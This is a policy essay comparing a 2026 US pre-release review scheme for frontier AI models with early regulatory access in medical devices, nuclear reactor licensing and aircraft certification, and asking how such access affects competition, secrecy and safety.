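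Stern roughly estimates that the delay cost a pioneer at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, about 7% of the cost of bringing such a device to market. But the average pioneer then had 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device in the same code. Many companies would wait seven extra months for almost four years without a direct competitor, so the study doesn't show that going first is a bad bargain, even though it is expensive.

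Stern used data on 183 cardiovascular devices to test whether the delay arises because reviewers need time to understand new technology. The FDA sometimes gives a new code to a redesign of a familiar device, such as a defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, so a device can be first in its code without being new to reviewers. After Stern controlled for whether the technology was new, devices that were first in their code still took five to seven months longer, and novelty itself made no clear difference.

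Approval times seemed to depend on whether companies and reviewers knew what an application should contain. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, in 2002. It approved four of these stents before it published criteria for judging them in 2008. It published similar guidance for three other groups of cardiovascular devices, and average approval times in the four groups fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months. To check whether approvals had been speeding up everywhere, Stern matched each device with two similar ones from groups that had no guidance, and still found a drop of 6.1 months, or about 41%. Only 15 of the applications came after the guidance, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

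Stern advised the FDA to publish guidance sooner, or to encourage companies to work with it early in development and help it write standards before anyone applies. There is evidence that such contact can help newcomers. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives developers of promising drugs closer guidance from officials, shortened clinical development by 23% with no effect on the drugs' later safety record, and that less experienced firms benefited most.

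The device findings support early talks in general more than they support the August framework. Later device makers saved months once the FDA had published what it had learned. If AI companies do the work of teaching officials and the officials keep the resulting criteria private, competitors who weren't part of the talks save very little time.

Drugs show the opposite pattern. In Stern's analysis of 693 drugs, approval took about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry, consistent with the study by Carpenter and colleagues. Stern points out that drug applications follow well-defined requirements, whereas devices vary so much that the FDA often can't state its expectations in advance. Frontier AI looks more like devices in this respect, though nobody has published the review times needed to test the comparison.

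Small firms appear to avoid going first. Financially constrained companies made up 7 to 17% of pioneers in cardiovascular devices and 14 to 23% of followers, depending on the definition, although the difference is statistically weak. Supporters of early access can argue that large firms spare small ones the expense of going first, while critics can argue that this expense keeps small firms out of the newest markets, where a pioneer has years without competitors. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) gives the critics some support. It reports that when the FDA loosened its rules for certain types of device, innovation in those types rose, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Such firms may benefit more from lighter requirements than from a well-informed regulator.

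### What access costs AI developers

An AI developer that joins the American system gives up some secrecy. CAISI's test copies often have their safeguards reduced or removed, and a thief who stole one would get it in that state. Despite the confidentiality terms, officials also have interests of their own. The order directs agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A developer may therefore be giving the government a tool for its own hacking.

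Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to talk to the government just to learn whether the scheme applies to it, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Delay is a smaller problem than it would have been under the rejected draft, which would have made a 90-day review mandatory, as The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reported. Thirty days is also short compared with the 7.2 months in Stern's study. But AI developers replace their models far more often than device makers replace pacemakers, and a competitor that skips the review can launch first.

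Early access also exposes developers to intervention, because officials who know what an unreleased model can do are better placed to demand changes or restrict it, as they did with OpenAI and Anthropic in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the head of an intelligence agency decides on coverage, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Cooperating also gives developers little protection. Anthropic had been working with the testing centre since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk because it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported.

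Companies still take part despite the burdens. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing builds trust in AI systems and helps the company stay ahead of cyberattacks and other misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. Since the American scheme is voluntary, the developers that join presumably expect the benefits to outweigh the burdens, or fear what would happen if they refused. It remains unclear whether developers benefit overall.

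### What governments took from the 2023 proposals

Much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed now exists in the United States in voluntary form. The government has a testing centre and a pre-release review. On December 3, 2026, the White House published new commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

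The compulsory parts have fared worse. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report certain test results to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2023 paper said voluntary measures would probably not be enough for frontier models, and it was open to licensing the riskiest ones. Trump's order expressly does not authorise such licensing.

The paper also warned that regulators would probably depend on companies for expertise, which could tilt the rules towards industry, and that even a well-informed regulator could strengthen incumbents. These warnings matter more for early access. The paper recommended involving academics, consumer representatives and other groups in writing standards, making former officials wait before joining companies they had regulated, and helping small developers with the cost of compliance. The White House has adopted early examination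 of models but has done little publicly to add these protections.

### Whether the learning has to be secret

Officials could presumably gather expertise without hiding the rules. The FDA publishes the criteria in its guidance to device makers without having to reveal any company's designs. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted public comment on AI standards.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a hacking test is different because developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make a high score mean less. Some tasks might also teach real methods of attack, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what to steal from an unreleased model's test results. The 2023 paper reflects part of this concern and recommends that regulators limit sensitive information to a small number of staff under clear rules on classification.

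This reply justifies secrecy about test questions, results and unrepaired flaws, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping the rest of the framework secret. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing which office to call, who may apply or how a developer can contest a decision. The fact that the review may last 30 days is already public in the order.

The threshold is a harder case because a small developer that knew roughly where it lay could prepare for a review, but could also keep a model just below it. Companies that officials brief in private can do the same, so hiding the threshold only from outsiders does not remove the risk of gaming.

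### What supporters would have to show

Supporters could make much of their case with ordinary records. CAISI could describe a test that it rewrote after examining an unreleased model, or a danger that a developer had missed and fixed before launch because of the centre's work. To show that the head start helped, supporters would need to report how many serious flaws had repairs installed before attackers could use a comparable model, not just how many flaws partners found. And if the lessons from the first companies really benefit everyone, later developers should get through review faster and more cheaply, including those not invited in August.

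Even a good record on all of this would justify only examining models early. To justify briefing a few companies in private, supporters would have to show that officials would have learned less, or defenders would have had less time, if every developer had been able to read the terms on August 4.

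## What nuclear licensing shows about early access and new entrants

Nuclear power is a good test of whether early access raises or lowers the cost of entering a market, because the American government controlled who could learn about reactors before anyone was selling them. In the 1950s officials chose which companies could read secret designs. Later officials let anyone apply but charged by the hour for review. Since 2025 the government has also let selected companies build test reactors without the usual licence. Most of those companies are start-ups, which is some evidence against the claim that early access protects established firms.

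### Secret reactor data in the 1950s

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of American reactors and their fuel. Nearly everything about how reactors worked was secret. A power company could not judge whether a reactor might one day make cheap electricity, because its engineers had no right to see the designs.

In 1951 the AEC opened its files to four industrial teams, which paid for their own studies. Dow Chemical worked with Detroit Edison, Monsanto with Union Electric, the engineering firm Bechtel with Pacific Gas and Electric, and Commonwealth Edison with another Illinois utility. Their engineers obtained security clearances, studied the AEC's work and reported on the kinds of reactors that industry might build. Other companies interested in nuclear power had to do without the data or persuade the AEC to admit them.

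Congress ended the government's monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. The AEC then widened access to the data. From 1955 a company could apply for an access permit if it could show that its business had a use for the information. Staff still needed clearances, but the company no longer had to belong to an AEC-approved team. In the same year the AEC declassified much of its civilian reactor research for an international conference in Geneva.

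Several members of the original teams became early owners of nuclear plants. Commonwealth Edison opened Dresden 1 in Illinois in 1960, and Detroit Edison led the group behind Fermi 1 in Michigan, which partly melted down in 1966. Dow and Monsanto never became reactor makers. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had learned the business largely as government contractors, came to dominate reactor sales. Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine and then the one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957. General Electric ran the AEC's plutonium works at Hanford and a laboratory for naval reactors.

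So reading the files seems to have helped less than being paid to build reactors. The comparison is rough, since both companies were already very large makers of electrical equipment and might have led the market anyway.

Whether the AEC's programmes raised or lowered the barrier to entry depends on what they are compared with. Even the four-team programme let in companies that would have known nothing under complete secrecy, but it gave a few companies a head start of several years that they would not have had under open publication. The permits of 1955 made that head start much less valuable because the AEC no longer chose the companies, although it kept some secrecy by still requiring clearances.

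### An antitrust check on licences

Some members of Congress worried in 1954 that a few private companies would end up controlling a technology developed with public money. Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act therefore required the AEC to notify the Attorney General before issuing a commercial reactor licence. The Attorney General then had to advise whether the licence would tend to create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws.

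For years the check had little effect, because the AEC licensed early power plants as research and development facilities, which did not need it. Congress closed this gap in 1970. Most of the disputes that followed were about electricity. Small municipal utilities and rural cooperatives complained that large neighbours refused to sell them a share of a nuclear plant or to transmit power to them. Regulators required Alabama Power to offer a rural cooperative part of its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 1982.

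This was a real remedy, and an unusual one for a safety regulator to have. But it helped small buyers of a new technology and did little for its small makers, because the review took place when a utility applied for a licence. By then, the reactor's designer had long since received any benefit it would get from early data or government contracts.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the section 105 review for new applications, so no one now has to review competition before a new reactor gets its licence. Supporters argued that the review duplicated the work of other agencies, and the ordinary antitrust laws still apply.

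### Paying to talk to the regulator

Congress split up the AEC in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Licensing passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research eventually went to the Department of Energy. The split is also relevant to the disputes over the 2026 rule.

A developer can begin pre-application engagement with the NRC without an invitation, years before it applies for anything. Holtec, for example, has been in such talks over a pair of small reactors it plans to build at the Palisades site in Michigan. A developer sends papers on difficult points to the NRC staff, who reply with questions and comments. It may also submit a topical report on a single issue, such as how to calculate the core's behaviour after a loss of coolant. Once the NRC approves the report, the developer can cite it in later applications. Many of the meetings are open to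 the public, and the NRC posts much of the correspondence after removing trade secrets, so competitors can follow at least part of the discussion.

By law, the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills applicants for staff time, including time spent on talks before they apply. The full rate in fiscal 2025 was a little over $300 an hour. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) notes that the ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees for newer kinds of reactor. The reduced rate, which began in October 2025, was less than half the full rate. A hypothetical 20,000-hour review would cost roughly $6 million at the full rate and $3 million at the reduced one.

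Hourly billing raises the cost of licensing a new type of reactor, because the first applicant pays for the time reviewers spend learning about it. Developers also pay for the extra time reviewers spend on unclear documents, so a large company with experienced licensing staff will usually be billed for fewer hours for the same design. Still, NuScale's experience suggests that the NRC's fees are a small part of the cost of entering the market.

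### NuScale's certification

NuScale, an Oregon company, began pre-application talks in 2008 for a small modular reactor that could be built in a factory. It applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification appeared in the Federal Register in January 2023 (McDermott, 2023, *1st small modular nuclear reactor certified for use in US*), about six years after the application and fifteen after the first talks.

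NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing the application. Neither figure includes NRC reviewers' time. Even if the reviewers had needed 100,000 hours, their bill at today's full rate would have been only about $32 million, or 6% of NuScale's reported spending. Most of NuScale's money went on designing the reactor, testing parts of it and documenting the results to the standard the NRC requires. Cheaper reviewer hours and earlier meetings can reduce this cost only if a company uses them to learn which tests it can skip.

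Different companies could reuse different parts of NuScale's work. McDermott reported that a company that wants to build a power plant can pick the certified 50-megawatt design and apply for a licence. It doesn't have to reargue the safety questions that the certification settled. This makes entry cheaper for plant owners, but only if they buy NuScale's product.

NuScale could reuse its own work too. When the certification appeared, it was already asking the NRC to approve a more powerful version with 77-megawatt modules. The NRC accepted that application in July 2023 and approved the design less than two years later, in May 2025. Similarly, Kairos Power, another developer, received a construction permit for its Hermes test reactor in 2023. The permit for Hermes 2 followed in 2024 after a review of less than 18 months, according to comments that Beyond Nuclear (2026) and twelve other groups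 sent to the NRC.

Rival designers got much less. They can read the public parts of the NRC's safety evaluation and learn, for instance, that the agency accepted a reactor able to shut down and cool itself without safety-grade electrical power. That precedent is more useful for another small water-cooled reactor than for one cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium, and NuScale keeps its test data in either case. In Stern's study of medical devices, later applicants saved months once the regulator had published general criteria, but a certification covers a single product, and only some of its reasoning applies to other products.

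Going first did not secure NuScale a market, either. The company had spent years in talks with its regulator and had the only certified product of its kind, and the Energy Department had approved $1.4 billion in matching support for its first planned plant, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The project's backers still cancelled it in 2023. The project also faced rising costs and hesitant customers, so its cancellation does not show that early access was worthless.

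### The Energy Department's pilot

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. Executive Order 14301 directed the Energy Department to start a pilot programme for test reactors outside the national laboratories, and Executive Order 14300 covered how the NRC should treat the results. According to Utility Dive, the department said the Atomic Energy Act allowed it to authorise reactors under its own "sufficient control", so the test reactors would need no NRC licence. In its request for applications, the department also promised approved designs a fast track to a commercial licence later.

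The Department of Energy published the request on June 18, 2025, and the first deadline was July 21. Companies could apply on a rolling basis after that, according to the department's programme page. *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors* (2025) lists technological readiness, financial viability and a detailed plan for starting the reactor among the criteria. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs* gives the full list of eight technical categories, which included fuel supply, site and funding. A company could describe a reactor in five weeks but could hardly find a site and investors in that time. Newcomers could win a place, but those still looking for money in June 2025 would have struggled to do so.

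On August 12 the Department of Energy (2025) chose ten companies with eleven projects: Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura Resources, Oklo, Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics. None is a traditional reactor maker such as Westinghouse or General Electric. Each company has to pay for its own reactor from design to decommissioning, so the government gave permission rather than money. The department also said that seeking its authorisation would help the companies "unlock private funding". It was thus advertising official review as a way to attract business, an effect that is still only a forecast in the AI dispute.

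The department wanted at least three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026, and four did. Antares was first, in early June, and Valar followed two weeks later. Deployable Energy's reactor went critical around the start of July, and Aalo's in the early hours of July 4, according to EnergyTech's *Happy Birthday, America*. The Department of Energy (2026) called Aalo's test a "zero-power" demonstration, and EnergyTech uses the same term for Antares's and Deployable's. A zero-power test, in which the reactor produces almost no heat, confirms the physics of the core but provides little evidence of how the fuel, pumps and metal will behave after months at full temperature.

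Only three of the four companies were among the original ten. The fourth, Deployable Energy, joined in April 2026 through a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, and overtook most of the companies that had been in since the previous August. According to EnergyTech, Deployable's reactor and those of Antares and Aalo are at the Idaho National Laboratory, although the pilot's stated aim was to have reactors outside the national laboratories. Access to a federal site with nuclear experience may have been as valuable as the exemption from licensing.

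Progress among the others varies, and a place in the pilot has not guaranteed a working reactor. Oklo's Groves test reactor in Texas reached criticality in August, when Deep Fission had just received approval for the safety design of its underground reactor (World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026)). In November Oklo announced that the department had cleared Groves to move into research, testing and training (The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026)). Last Energy received approval for its final safety analysis in October and was waiting for a readiness review, with no public start-up date (The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026)).

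### How a test reactor can support a commercial licence

A test reactor authorised by the Energy Department can't sell power to the public. Its developer still needs an NRC licence to do that, so the value of the pilot depends partly on how much of the earlier work the NRC will accept.

Under the NRC's existing rules, the developer of a novel reactor has two ways to show that its safety features work. It can use analysis, test programmes, operating experience or a mixture of these, provided it also examines how the features affect one another and has enough data to check its computer models. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions.

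The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026), a rule proposed on April 2, would have added a third way. An applicant could rely on information from a design that the Energy Department or the Pentagon had authorised, if that design had been tested and had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". The applicant would have to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfied NRC regulations and separately address any changes in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the first review.

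Suppose a company has tested a small reactor in the Idaho desert and wants to install a commercial version beside a data centre in Ohio. It could cite the test results to show that the shutdown system works, but not that the plant would survive a flood on the Ohio River or that its fuel would last for years, unless the earlier review had covered those questions. How much work this saves depends on how closely the commercial plant resembles the test reactor. Last Energy has planned for this, and says its pilot uses the same full-scale core as the plant it intends to sell.

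The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the final rule on October 22, after receiving 136 comments. The rule moves the new option of using a prior authorisation into its own paragraph. An applicant can use the authorisation to show what the existing rules on safety features require it to show, and must explain how the authorisation satisfies those rules. This change matters because the April draft could be read as offering a substitute for the older tests. The final rule also adds examples of information that can support an application, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

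The rule took effect on November 25 (Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*). Two days earlier, the NRC had published guidance on how to use it, after taking comments on a draft since April (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026)). The draft covered whole reactor designs and major portions of them (Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026)). The rule favors developers that have a tested reactor to cite. It gives nobody privileged information of the kind that AI companies received in August, because developers outside the pilot can read all of these documents.

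Nobody knows yet how large that advantage is. In April the NRC said it expected savings for applicants and itself but could not usefully quantify them. Jeremy Bowen, who runs the NRC's office for advanced reactors, said that once another department had thoroughly tested a design, "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Unveils Plans to Streamline Reactor Reviews with DOE/DOW Data* (2026)).

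NRC staff can also learn about a design while the Energy Department is still reviewing it. Guidance released in January lets them observe, ask questions and submit comments, according to *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026). This resembles pre-application engagement, except that the developer must already be dealing with another department. It may also prevent surprises later, since the NRC can point out missing evidence before the test reactor is finished.

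The NRC hardly considered how the rule would affect competition. Federal law requires agencies to check whether a new rule will significantly affect many small businesses. The NRC certified that this one would not, reasoning that it affected only the licensing and operation of power plants and that the companies owning them were unlikely to be small. That may be true of plant owners, but the rule matters at least as much to the companies that design reactors, some of which are start-ups with no revenue from electricity. The April notice cites section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act among its legal authorities, although Congress ended that section's antitrust review for new applications two decades earlier.

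### Safety objections

The thirteen groups led by Beyond Nuclear asked the NRC to withdraw the April proposal. They argued that the law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, whereas the proposal referred to a design's ability to function "safely" without defining the word. They also objected that the NRC would accept other agencies' findings without checking them. Their broadest argument, which appealed to the 1974 split, was that the new route would bring the Energy Department's "promotional biases" back into licensing.

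The groups also argued that Congress had given the NRC authority over the kind of reactors in the pilot. The Energy Reorganization Act, which created the NRC, puts it in charge of demonstration reactors operated to show whether a design is suitable for commercial use, and the Energy Department describes its pilot as a way to fast-track commercial licensing. They also pointed out that earlier developers with federal support, including TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, had all gone through the NRC.

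Beyond Nuclear wants to phase out nuclear power, so it would probably oppose any faster route. Critics without that aim included the Oregon Department of Energy and New York's energy research agency, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Some commenters feared that independent civilian experts would be unable to check evidence based on classified military data, and that test programmes might allow more risk than a commercial plant should. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists had warned in May 2025 that bypassing the NRC made a serious accident virtually certain. His prediction covers a much wider set of policies than this rule, and the short, low-power tests completed by July neither confirm nor refute it.

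The NRC replied that the rule neither transfers its functions to another agency nor allows it to skip an independent review. The final wording answers part of the criticism, since applicants must still meet every existing requirement, but it doesn't settle how closely reviewers will examine work someone else has already approved. Under an agreement the two agencies signed in October 2025, NRC reviews of such reactors will focus only on new risks or safety issues (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*). Reviewers instructed to concentrate on changes are less likely to find mistakes in the unchanged parts of a design.

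The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were its most experienced people, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut almost 200 more posts, FedScoop reported. An agency short of experts has a reason to rely on earlier findings even when it should question them, although reusing good test results is sensible at any level of staffing.

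### Chosen and unchosen entrants

The pilot has lowered a barrier for some newcomers. Several young companies have run reactors within about a year of being selected, while NuScale needed six years from its application to get a design certified. The comparison overstates the pilot's advantage, because certifying a commercial design is different from permitting a test reactor. Even so, a start-up that has operated a reactor has evidence that NuScale could not include in its paper application.

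The advantage goes to companies that can use the new route. Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) says in passing that the rule could make licensing more efficient for developers "able to take advantage" of the other departments' authorisations. The rule places no new burden on anyone else, but it can still put one small company at a disadvantage to another. If two start-ups have similar reactors and only one can reuse its earlier review, the other will spend more and probably reach customers later.

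Oklo and a company it owned received three of the pilot's eleven projects, or 27%. Two went to Oklo itself and one to Atomic Alchemy, an isotope producer that Oklo had bought in March 2025. The pilot gave Oklo a second way forward after the NRC denied its first licence application in January 2022 for lack of information about the design. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sat on Oklo's board before taking office. Oklo's share of the projects and Wright's former role are good reasons to ask how the department ranked the applications, but a former board seat is not evidence of favouritism, and Oklo has since put a reactor into operation.

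Chosen companies also have opportunities to influence the rules. At an NRC meeting in July, Radiant's chief nuclear officer, Rita Baranwal, proposed that the NRC, the Energy Department and the Pentagon accept a single safety case, the body of evidence that a reactor is safe. She hoped Radiant's reactor would be the "poster child" for the idea, and a senior NRC official responded warmly, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC considers DOE- and Pentagon-authorized reactor pathway* (2026). Valar and Deep Fission, both in the pilot, submitted comments in favour of the NRC's rule.

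Physical test space is a tighter constraint than paperwork. In April 2026, Radiant took possession of DOME, a test building at the Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory describes it as the only one in the country where developers can run fuelled reactor experiments inside a containment structure. Power Magazine's *DOE Opens Nuclear Energy Launch Pad and DOME Test Bed* (2026) explains that the building holds one experiment at a time, usually for one to two years, and that the next user can expect to start after July 2027 at the earliest. A second company with an equally good reactor could lose more than a year because the building is occupied, and more openness about the rules would not prevent that delay.

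Companies that are not chosen at first can still join later, however. The Launch Pad drew its first four participants from earlier applicants, but it then opened applications to everyone and still considers them on a rolling basis. On August 24 it added 13 projects, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026). The second round includes fuel companies as well as reactor developers (World Nuclear News' *US Launch Pad supports reactor and fuel projects* (2026)). Deployable Energy joined late and still finished near the front.

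An open application process may still favour companies that have already raised money. Launch Pad applicants must show adequate finances and a mature supply chain, and they pay the government's costs of authorising their reactors as well as their own. The department can accept "all, some, or none" of the applications and may give priority to projects that promise earlier results. These conditions are reasonable for anyone proposing to run a reactor, but they make a start-up with a promising idea and little capital unlikely to get in. A company that does get in can use its selection to raise more money. Oklo, which was already in the pilot, also won a Launch Pad project.

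Established companies also have a route through the Army, which in August chose five suppliers of small reactors for its bases, with contracts worth up to $2.2 billion. Antares and Radiant were in the pilot, but the other three were Westinghouse, General Atomics and BWXT, all long-standing nuclear contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), written when the rule was still a proposal, pointed out that developers could use data from military reactors to speed up commercial licensing of the same design. The Army programme also pays its suppliers, unlike the pilot. If General Electric and Westinghouse gained more from government contracts in the 1950s than others gained from reading the files, the Army programme may eventually matter more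 to the market than the pilot does.

A company also does not need to be chosen for the pilot to build a reactor. TerraPower received an NRC construction permit in March 2026 for its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the NRC was reviewing X-energy's application for a plant in Texas that spring. Both have large cost-sharing awards from the Energy Department, and the pilot does not provide such awards. So some competitors outside the pilot are well supported, and the companies most at risk are those with neither a subsidy nor a test authorisation.

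The outcome for developers outside the pilot will depend partly on the NRC's shrinking staff. The NRC says that reusing earlier reviews will increase its capacity, which could benefit everyone in the queue. If it instead puts its remaining experts on the pilot designs, the other developers will wait longer. Because the NRC bills by the hour, researchers should be able in a few years to compare the hours it charged for designs with and without a prior authorisation, and to see whether reviews of designs without one became slower or faster after November 2026.

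## What aircraft certification shows about trusting experienced firms

The United States gives experienced aircraft makers two privileges that newcomers lack at first. A company that knows the regulator well can have its own employees make safety findings for the government, and a company with an approved aircraft can modify it without meeting every rule written since. Boeing relied on both for the 737 MAX. Two of these jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation therefore offers evidence on whether trusting established firms keeps others out and how it affects safety.

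### How an aircraft gets approved

An airliner needs a type certificate, which is the government's approval of its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it after a long process. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides this process into seven phases, including the later approval of the factory.

The company first briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for certification. The two sides then work out which rules the design must meet, and the FAA formally sets this list, called the certification basis. If the aircraft has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA can also grant exemptions, or accept an unusual feature that is as safe as the standard one. Next, the company writes plans for proving that the design meets each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation.

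The company then prepares its factory for an FAA audit and builds prototypes. FAA staff check that the prototypes match the approved drawings, examine the engineering data and oversee flight tests. The FAA issues the type certificate once the company has met every requirement. A separate production certificate lets the company manufacture the aircraft in quantity.

Any company may start this process without an invitation, and every applicant gives the early briefing. Experience is most useful while the company and the FAA are agreeing on the rules and the proof. A company that has done this before knows which tests the FAA accepted last time, while a newcomer may design and build a wiring layout before finding out that it can't prove the layout safe.

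### Who may certify for the FAA

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. The FAA used that power to create the current scheme for companies in its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) sets up a unit of employees who act for the FAA but remain on the company's payroll. The FAA supervises them and can reserve findings for itself, and no member of the unit may issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved.

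*Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to have enough facilities, resources and people for the work, relevant experience, and "sufficient experience with FAA requirements, processes, and procedures". The FAA may grant the authority to an eligible applicant only if there is a need for it.

The experience requirement is sensible because a company shouldn't judge its own wings by rules it has never used. But a newcomer can gain experience with FAA procedures only by going through them without the authority. The regulation doesn't specify how many years of experience a company needs, or whether experience its employees gained at another company counts.

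Only 72 organisations held the authority at the end of 2025, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. The FAA's aircraft certification service oversaw 63 of them, and the service that deals with pilots and airlines oversaw the other nine. The plan also lists 1,312 approved manufacturers, so even if all 63 were manufacturers, they would make up less than 5% of the total. Exclusion is somewhat less severe than this share suggests, because many approved manufacturers make only a few parts and have little use for a certification unit.

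The units also vary widely in size. The regulation requires only two people. Boeing's unit had about 1,500, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. That is about 60 people in Boeing's unit for each FAA engineer or technical project manager. GE Aerospace and the business-jet maker Gulfstream hold the authority too. Even GE, which had made engines for decades, took almost two years to set up its unit, according to slides from the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025).

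The authority mainly saves a company time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new aircraft needs 1,000 findings and FAA engineers can make ten a week. A company without an ODA waits 100 weeks for them. If a competitor has an ODA and its own staff may make 800 of the findings, the FAA needs only 20 weeks for the rest. The real saving is usually smaller, because testing and redesign often take longer than the paperwork. But FAA engineers are scarce. The agency hired 60 in fiscal 2025 and planned to hire 90 the next year.

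Newcomers have a partial substitute, because the FAA also appoints individuals. It had 1,889 such designees for aircraft certification at the end of 2025, and some are consulting engineers whom a start-up can hire. These designees may become scarcer. The FAA reissued its instructions on delegation in October 2025 as *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). The new order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of organisations, according to the trade association NATA in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). NATA was writing about charter operators and pilot testing, so the change may not affect engineers. If it did, small manufacturers would lose their easiest way to hire people with certification experience.

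### Amending an old certificate

An established maker's second advantage comes from its aircraft rather than its staff. Under the changed-product rule, a company that modifies an approved design can apply to amend the existing type certificate. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* normally requires the changed parts, and any areas the change affects, to meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The rest of the aircraft may remain under the older rules.

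Even for the affected parts, the company may use an earlier version of a rule if the FAA finds that the design change isn't significant, that the current version "would not contribute materially to the level of safety", or that complying with it would be impractical. The company can't go back further than the rules in the original certificate.

If a jet approved in 1990 gets new engines in 2026, the engines and the wing structure that carries them must meet the 2026 rules, but an untouched cabin door may still follow the 1990 rules. A competitor with an entirely new aircraft must meet the 2026 rules for its door as well.

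The FAA wrote the rule partly to shrink this advantage. By 2000, manufacturers were making fewer completely new aircraft and more modifications of old ones. The FAA (2000) wanted any significant change to meet the latest standards as far as practicable. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company must apply for a new certificate if a change is extensive enough.

In 2011 the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that a new Boeing airliner would cost about $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most of the $7 billion difference probably had little to do with regulation. A new airliner needs a new fuselage, new wings and new factory tools under any set of rules, so an established maker would still save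 that money by updating an existing model if the changed-product rule disappeared.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing hadn't planned to modify the 737 again. In January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that a new small aircraft was probably the right answer. But Airbus had just launched a version of its A320 with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel, and American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

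Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the 737 MAX and the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA classed them together as a significant change, so the affected areas had to meet current rules unless Boeing won exceptions. Boeing sought one for the system that warns pilots of faults. Most new airliners since 1982 have had a display that ranks faults by urgency, but the 737 did not. In an internal presentation from June 2012, Boeing staff warned of considerable cost and delay if the MAX had to comply. They recommended arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and asked the finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story". They also wanted support from the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

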